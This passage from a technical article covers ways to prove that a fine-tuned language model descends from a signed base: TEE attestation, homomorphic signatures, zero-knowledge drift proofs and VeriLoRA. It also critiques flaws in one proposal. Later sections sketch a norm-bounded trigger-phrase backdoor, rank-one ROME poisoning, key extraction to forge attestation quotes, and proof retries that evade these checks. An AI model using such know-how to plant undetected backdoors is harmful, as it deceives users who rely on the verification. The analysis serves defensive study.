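where Opt is a known program for fine-tuning, quantising or pruning. If the toy fine-tuner had used PAL\*M, the quote would have contained 26 as the digest of the base, whatever the fine-tuner wanted people to believe. The verifier sees only digests, so the weights and the data can stay secret.

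Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so PAL\*M reads records from the disk in random order and hashes each one to a number as it arrives. It multiplies these numbers modulo a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. For example, three records that hash to 3, 5 and 7 always give 6 modulo 11. PAL\*M attaches each record's position before hashing it, so the result changes if an attacker swaps two records on the disk.

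Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the extra time on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. For fine-tuning they trained LoRA adapters.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.3 min | 268.8 min | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Quantisation | 774 s | 813 s | 5% |

These overheads are low, but both columns come from a machine that already had TDX switched on, so they leave out any slowdown from TDX itself. The tests also used a single graphics processor. Companies train models the size of Composer 2 across many machines, which Chantasantitam and colleagues leave to future work.

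The quantisation step used AWQ, whose output may be hard to reproduce bit for bit. This doesn't prevent verification, because the verifier relies on the quote and doesn't have to repeat the quantisation.

PAL\*M can also produce a quote for a conversation with a model. A user who never sees the weights could combine this quote with the one for the fine-tune to learn that the answers came from a model with a particular signed ancestor. Producing the conversation quote increased the total time for a session of 50 questions from 227 to 256 seconds.

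A quote covers only one run, so a fine-tuner could secretly train somebody else's model first and then use the result as the base for an attested run. The quote would be correct, but it would contain a base digest that no known developer had signed. A verifier should treat the origin of such a chain as unknown.

### Whom the hardware asks users to trust

Users of PAL\*M have to trust Intel and NVIDIA to have built their hardware correctly and kept their signing keys secret. They also need to know that the software with the given digest does what its name suggests. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, to verify that their protocol meets its security goals, assuming the hardware's protection holds.

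PAL\*M is designed to withstand an operator who controls all the other software on the machine. It does not cover physical attacks, and a fine-tuner who owns the machine can open the case. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and extracted the keys that sign quotes. They could then run work outside the protected area of a graphics processor and still pass NVIDIA's check. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processor generations, including the one in the PAL\*M prototype, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope.

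A fine-tuner with an extracted key could sign a quote for training that never took place, and the chain would again pass verification despite being false. A quote is therefore more convincing if the fine-tuner rented the machine from a cloud company that has no stake in the model's ancestry. The user then has to trust that company to keep people away from the hardware.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that checks a fine-tuning job by repeating only parts of it in protected memory. It is meant for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they never see. The company publishes a digest of the base model and trains at full speed on ordinary hardware. It also sends the customer digests of the intermediate results at the edges of small blocks of the computation, for example four layers over three training steps. Afterwards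 the customer picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment repeats them.

AFTUNE can therefore handle models too large for protected memory. But some blocks go unchecked, so the customer has only a chance of catching a company that cheats. The comparison also has to tolerate small rounding differences, which could leave room for small deliberate changes. The customer still has to trust the maker of the processor that repeats the blocks. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust any hardware, but they take far more computation.

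## Proofs that a fine-tuned model stayed close to its base

A developer who expects other people to modify a model might want a signature that stays valid after some changes and becomes invalid after any other. EUF-CMA rules this out. Cryptographers have built schemes that define forgery differently, but these schemes can't handle changes as complicated as training. Another approach leaves the base model's signature unchanged and adds a proof that the fine-tuned weights differ from the base weights only within agreed limits. An April 2026 proposal of this kind contains serious errors, though most look repairable.

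### Signatures that survive a calculation

A *homomorphic signature scheme* lets anyone turn signatures on data into a signature on the result of a calculation with that data, without the private key. *Homomorphic Signatures for Polynomial Functions* (Boneh and Freeman, 2011) describes the first such scheme for polynomials, which are calculations made up of additions and multiplications. The signer signs each number $m_i$ separately, together with its position and a tag for the whole dataset. An extra algorithm, Evaluate, takes these signatures and a function $f$ and outputs a signature on $f(m_1, \dots, m_k)$. The verifier gets the result, the derived signature, the tag and $f$.

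Each signature in the scheme has the message as its remainder under one modulus and a label for the message's position as its remainder under another. If the moduli are 11 and 13, the number 69 has the right remainders for the message 3 with label 4, and −6 has the right remainders for the message 5 with label 7. Their sum, 63, has remainders 8 and 11, which are the sums of the messages and of the labels. Their product, −414, has remainders 4 and 2, which are the remainders of $3 \times 5$ and $4 \times 7$. A verifier who knows the labels can therefore check both the result and the function that produced it.

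Anyone can find a number with two given remainders, so this miniature version is not secure. In the real scheme, each signature is a long list of numbers treated as a vector in many dimensions, and the verifier accepts only vectors below a certain length. Finding such a short vector from scratch requires the private key.

Boneh and Freeman redefined forgery to match. The adversary wins if the verifier accepts a message $m^*$ for a function $f$ and a tag, and either

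- the signer never used that tag, or
- the signer did use it, but $m^*$ is not $f$ applied to the data signed under it.

A correctly derived signature is therefore no longer a forgery, but a signature on any other result still is.

This would work for the toy model with four weights. Its output is a sum of weights times inputs, so anyone could derive the developer's signature on the output 2 when all four inputs are 1. A step of gradient descent on this model also uses only sums and fixed multiples of the weights, plus a constant. The developer can allow for the constant by also signing the number 1. After scaling everything to whole numbers, a fine-tuner could publish four new weights with signatures derived from the developer's, and a verifier could check exactly which training step produced them from the original weights.

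### Why training is out of reach

Real networks have many layers, and each layer multiplies its weights by numbers that depend on the weights of earlier layers. Even without the nonlinear parts, the output of a network with $L$ layers is a polynomial of degree $L$ in the weights, and a training step has degree $2L - 1$. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so after $T$ steps the degree is $(2L-1)^T$. With two layers and ten steps, the degree is $3^{10} = 59{,}049$.

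Boneh and Freeman's scheme handles only polynomials with small coefficients and a low degree that the signer fixes in advance. Each multiplication makes the signature vector longer, and after too many, the verifier can no longer tell an honest signature from a forged one. The scheme also can't handle rounding the weights after each step, because rounding is not a low-degree polynomial.

Size is another obstacle. For vectors with 1,024 coordinates, the formulas for the polynomial scheme give about 6 kilobytes of signature for each weight. Signatures for a model with 7 billion weights would take up about 43 terabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model.

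The verifier also needs the function $f$, which for a fine-tune includes all the training examples, so the data can't stay secret. The verifier then has to evaluate $f$ on the labels, which takes about as much work as repeating the training. *Homomorphic signatures with efficient verification for polynomial functions* presents schemes that reduce this work, but they too cover only polynomials of fixed degree.

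In 2015, cryptographers built homomorphic signatures that work for any computation up to a maximum *depth* that the signer sets. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the previous one's result. Quantisation has little depth, so a scheme like this could in principle derive a signature for the quantised file from the signature on the original. Training is much deeper because every step starts from the previous step's weights, and the derived signature grows with depth.

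### Committing to secret weights

The April 2026 proposal defines a goal called *fine-tuning integrity*. A company wants to show that its secret fine-tuned weights $W^*$ differ from a trusted base $W_0$ only in a permitted way. The proposal uses two cryptographic tools for this.

A *commitment* is a short string that fixes some data without revealing it. The company can make one by hashing the data together with a long random number, and can later *open* it by revealing the data and the number. A commitment should be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the data from the string, and *binding*, so that the company can't open the same string to two different sets of data.

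A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the company publishes commitments $C_0$ and $C^*$ and proves that it can open them to weights that satisfy

$$W^* - W_0 \in \mathcal{F},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted changes. The difference $\Delta = W^* - W_0$ is called the *drift*. The proposal covers three kinds of limit, and a company can choose a different one for each matrix in the model.

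| Limit on the drift | Meaning | Fine-tuning that might fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded norm | The overall size of $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$ | Full training with small steps |
| Low rank | $\Delta$ has rank at most $r$ | A LoRA adapter merged into the base |
| Few changed entries | At most $k$ weights differ | Edits to selected weights |

### How the three proofs work

For the norm limit, a random procedure gives every entry of $\Delta$ a plus or minus sign and adds up the results. The sum is called a *random projection*. If the drift is small, the projection is usually small too. The company proves, without revealing the projections, that each of $m$ of them lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, where

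$$\tau = \varepsilon\sqrt{2 \ln(2m/\delta)}$$

and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that an honest company fails. For 100 projections and $\delta = 0.01$, $\tau$ is about $4.45\varepsilon$.

The rank proof turns the matrix into a polynomial in two variables, with the matrix entries as coefficients. For example, the matrix

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

becomes $1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY$. It has rank 1, so the polynomial splits into a single product, $(1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y)$. A matrix of rank $r$ gives a sum of $r$ such products. The company commits to the factors, and only then learns a random point at which it must show that both sides agree.

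Suppose the last entry is really 7. At $X = 5$ and $Y = 7$, the polynomial equals 275, while the claimed product equals 240, so the verifier rejects. In arithmetic modulo 101, a verifier that picks a random point would miss this false claim about 2% of the time. The proposal uses a modulus of at least $2^{256}$, which lowers the chance of a miss to less than $2^{-243}$ for typical matrices.

To show that only a limited number of entries changed, the company commits to a list of at most $k$ changes. The verifier then has the company multiply each weight by a separate random number, and compares the totals for the two models. Suppose the company raised the first stored integer of the toy model by 1 and the last by 3, but admits only the first change. If the random multipliers are 17, 5, 88 and 42, the totals differ by $17 + 126 = 143$, and the admitted change accounts for only 17. The remaining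 126 is 25 modulo 101, not 0, so the verifier rejects. The verifier would miss the hidden change only if the last multiplier were 0.

The rank test is exact, so an honest operator who merges an adapter into the base and rounds the result to 16 bits will fail it, because the rounding errors give the drift a much higher rank. The operator would need to store the merged weights without rounding, or keep the adapter separate and prove something about it.

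### Reported costs

The researchers measured a prototype on a workstation with 16 GB of memory. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, they report:

| Proof | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm, 40 projections | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s |
| Rank at most 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s |
| At most 100 changed entries | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s |

For matrices with between 1 million and 67 million entries, the proof size stays the same, while proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of entries. With Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, a proof of the norm limit would be only 192 bytes but would take about 11 hours to make.

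The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, using LoRA at rank 8. They applied the rank limit to the 48 attention matrices, a norm limit of 3.0 to the 24 feed-forward matrices and a limit of 200 changed entries to the embeddings. The combined proof is 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight differences. It took 6.2 minutes to generate on one processor core and 10.5 milliseconds to check.

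These times are probably too low, because the prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments. The GPT-2 result is also puzzling, because LoRA leaves the base weights unchanged, yet the layers without an adapter drifted by 0.3 to 2.9. The limit of 3.0 is just above the largest drift.

GPT-2 is small by current standards. A model with a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2.5, would split into about 62,000 matrices of the size in the table. At the reported rates, norm proofs for all of them would take up about 4 gigabytes and need about two weeks on a single core, though many cores could share the work.

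### A norm test that honest companies fail

The original version of the proposal limits the *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input vector. But it tests this limit with a random projection, whose size depends on the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The spectral and Frobenius norms of the drift can differ greatly. Suppose the drift is $\varepsilon$ times the identity matrix with 4,096 rows. It multiplies every input by $\varepsilon$, so its spectral norm is $\varepsilon$ and the policy permits it. But its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{4096}\,\varepsilon = 64\varepsilon$, which is also the standard deviation of a random projection. A projection stays within $4.45\varepsilon$ only about 6% of the time, so an honest company has less than a $10^{-120}$ chance of passing all 100 tests.

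A revised version solves this by using the Frobenius norm in the policy too. An honest company then passes with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. However, the revised proof that dishonest companies fail is also wrong. It claims that an accepted drift almost certainly has a norm of at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, where

$$(1+\gamma)^2 = \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With 100 projections and $\delta = 0.01$, the theorem allows a drift of about $1.47\varepsilon$. Suppose a company changes only one weight, by $4.4\varepsilon$. Every projection is then either $4.4\varepsilon$ or $-4.4\varepsilon$, so the company passes every time with three times the allowed drift. The first step of the proof is wrong because it uses a bound on how often a projection is *large* as if it bounded how often a projection is *small*.

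A weaker guarantee does hold. For random signs, the average of a projection's fourth power is at most three times the square of its average square. It follows that, if $\lVert\Delta\rVert_F > \tau$,

$$\Pr[\,|z| > \tau\,] \ge \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - \frac{\tau^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F^2}\right)^2,$$

where $z$ is one projection. With 100 projections, the test therefore catches any drift larger than $5.6\varepsilon$ at least 99% of the time, however the company spreads it over the weights.

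The reported experiment doesn't fit the stated threshold either. The prototype rejected 498 of 500 drifts with a norm of $1.5\varepsilon$, spread evenly over the weights. With 40 projections and $\delta = 0.005$, the threshold is $4.4\varepsilon$, almost three standard deviations of a projection. At least one of the 40 projections should exceed it only about 13% of the time, which would give about 63 rejections. The prototype presumably used a stricter test than the one described. Summing the squared projections would be a better test than checking each one separately, because the average square is an unbiased estimate of $\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2$.

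Even a failure rate of 0.5% would be too high, because a dishonest company can retry privately until a proof passes. The proposal derives its random choices from a hash of the commitments, a standard technique called the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, so that the company and verifier don't have to exchange messages. If a proof fails, the company can change the random number in a commitment to get new projections. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, it needs about 200 attempts on average, which takes about an hour at 19 seconds each. Raising the number of projections to about 400 would reduce the chance per attempt to $2^{-128}$ for any drift of at least $10\varepsilon$, but would probably make the proof about ten times as long. The other two proofs don't have this problem, because their chance of error is already tiny.

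### Openings that nobody knows

The original version also defines *soundness*, the property that a verifier rejects false claims, too weakly. The definition guarantees only that if the verifier accepts, then openings of the two commitments *exist* whose difference is permitted. This guarantees almost nothing, because a short commitment has a huge number of possible openings.

The toy hash can stand in for a commitment here. The signed model has the digest 26 and the fine-tuned one 405. Fine-tuning changed all four weights, so a company that claims to have changed only one is lying. But replacing the signed model's last stored integer, 15360, with 15257 also gives the digest 405:

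| Model | Stored integers | Digest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed base | 14848, 14336, 46080, 15360 | 26 |
| Real fine-tuned model | 14850, 14338, 46072, 15361 | 405 |
| Another file with the same digest | 14848, 14336, 46080, 15257 | 405 |

So there are openings of 26 and 405 that differ in a single weight, and the company's claim counts as true under the original definition. With a real hash function, such a file would almost certainly still exist, but nobody could find it.

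The definition should instead require that the company *knows* suitable openings. Cryptographers express this by requiring an efficient procedure, called an *extractor*, that can obtain the openings from any company that convinces the verifier. Binding then ensures that the extracted weights are the ones the company committed to, since otherwise the company and the extractor together would have opened one commitment to two different sets of weights.

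The revised proofs improve on the originals by relying on binding. But they refer to "the committed models" as if each commitment had only one possible content, and they don't construct an extractor for the whole proof. Designers can build commitments and proofs with extractors, so this gap looks easier to close than the one in the norm proof.

### Does a short proof need structure?

The researchers also argue that short proofs are possible only because the permitted changes have a simple structure. Without such structure, they say, a proof must grow in proportion to the number of weights $n$. Their example of unstructured changes is a rule that lets up to $t$ weights change in any way, where $t$ is a fixed fraction of $n$.

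This follows from a communication problem. Alice has the base weights and Bob has the fine-tuned ones, and Bob has to decide whether they differ in at most $t$ places or in at least $3t$. Alice sends Bob a proof. If every message that lets Bob decide needs on the order of $n$ bits, then so does the proof.

But Bob can decide from a much shorter message. Suppose $t$ is a tenth of $n$. Alice sends the weights at 100 random positions, and Bob counts how many differ from his. He should find about 10 or fewer in one case and about 30 or more in the other. If he uses 20 as the cutoff, he is wrong less than 1% of the time, whether the model has a million weights or a trillion. The theorem permits a constant error rate, so this short message contradicts the theorem's assumption. Distinguishing $t$ changes from $t + 1$ is a different problem, which does take on the order of $n$ bits. The argument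 also assumes that Alice can make the proof from the base weights alone, but making one requires both models.

A corrected bound would still matter little in practice, because it would apply only to proofs that withstand adversaries with unlimited computing power. Groth16, like the signatures on the models, is secure only against efficient adversaries, and its proofs take up 192 bytes for any rule that a program can check. The structure of the drift helps reduce the time needed to make a proof, not the proof's size.

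### What a sound proof would add to a signed base

With a repaired proof, Cursor could show its customers, without publishing Composer 2's weights, that the model descended from Kimi K2.5. If Moonshot had signed Kimi, a customer would check the signature on the public weights, compute the commitment $C_0$ from them, and check Cursor's proof against that commitment. Weight fingerprints require both sets of weights, and a signed statement of descent can name the wrong parent. A drift proof avoids both problems and doesn't require trust in a processor's manufacturer.

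In the toy chain with the false parent, the fine-tuned model is at a distance of 0.002 from its real base and 2.08 from the model the fine-tuner named. With a limit of 0.01, the fine-tuner couldn't prove the false claim. The limit must be far below the usual distance between unrelated models for the proof to be evidence of ancestry. Heavily retrained models such as Composer 2 may not meet such a limit. Distance is the same in both directions, so the proof doesn't show which model came first.

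The customer would still need evidence that Cursor's servers use the committed weights. A separate zero-knowledge proof for each answer could provide it, but these proofs are slow to generate. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes up to 25 seconds to prove a single run of the small GPT-2 model.

The greater limitation is that a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. In GPT-2, each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer receives 768 inputs. An attacker could use the whole norm limit of 3.0 on one unit by changing each of its incoming weights by about 0.108. Suppose the inputs for a trigger phrase are all 1 or −1, and the attacker gives each change the same sign as its input. The phrase then raises the unit's total by $768 \times 0.108 \approx 83$. For a text whose inputs have unrelated signs, the total typically changes by only about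 3. An attacker could use this difference to build a backdoor, and even a perfect norm proof would not detect it.

The other two limits don't prevent this kind of attack either. Huynh and Hardouin used ROME ("rank-one model editing") to make a model name Gagarin as the first man on the moon. ROME adds a matrix of rank 1 to one layer, so the poisoned model would have met a rank limit of 8. A limit on the number of changed entries doesn't restrict how much each one may change.

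The proposal acknowledges that its proofs constrain weights and not behaviour. It notes that if the output changes by at most $K$ per unit of drift in the weights, a drift of $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $K\varepsilon$. For deep networks, $K$ can be enormous. If each of 32 layers can amplify a disturbance by a factor of 1.5, together they can amplify it by a factor of $1.5^{32}$, or about 430,000. A customer therefore still has to test the fine-tuned model.

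### Proving the training

A company can prove that it carried out the training correctly, as an alternative to comparing the weights before and after. Liao and colleagues do this for LoRA. Their proof covers calculating the model's output, calculating the gradients and updating the adapter, while keeping the base weights, the adapter and the training data secret.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication. VeriLoRA represents each matrix as a polynomial whose values at certain points are the matrix entries. A standard method, the *sumcheck protocol*, reduces the claim that one matrix is the product of two others to a check of the three polynomials at a single random point. This doesn't work for steps such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. For these, the program uses tables with 65,536 precomputed entries, and the company proves that every value it used appears in the table.

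They tested six models with 3 to 13 billion weights on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor for data centres. The table shows what one training step on a single example required for the fastest and slowest models.

| | LLaMA-3.2-3B | OPT-13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the commitments | 156 s | 554 s |
| Size of the commitments | 136 MB | 233 MB |
| Proving one step | 122 s | 249 s |
| Verifying the proof | 1.9 s | 3.7 s |

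Liao and colleagues describe proving as about a thousand times slower than ordinary training, but their own figures suggest a smaller gap, at least for the 3-billion-weight model. An ordinary training step takes 0.89 seconds, and proving it takes about 140 times as long, or about 310 times including the commitments.

Even a modest fine-tune of 1,000 steps with 16 examples each would take about 23 days to prove on one A100, if the time grows in proportion to the number of examples. Verifying the proofs would take about 8 hours unless someone found a way to combine them. A drift proof takes much less computation because the amount doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

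VeriLoRA's soundness also depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute on the elliptic curve BLS12-381. It's unclear whether the US agencies' December warning applies to this curve. The drift proofs would use the same curve in a real system, and their commitments also require a *trusted setup*, in which someone generates a secret number and destroys it. Anyone who kept that number could prove false claims. Commitments based on hash functions would avoid both dependencies, but the proofs would be longer.

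*ZKLoRA*, by Roy, Potash and Villagra, describes a system that lets the seller of an adapter show a buyer that the adapter works with the intended base model before handing over the weights. The buyer learns nothing about how the seller trained it.

With VeriLoRA, the buyer would learn that the seller followed the stated procedure on the data it committed to. The proof would still be valid if that data contained examples designed to plant a backdoor.
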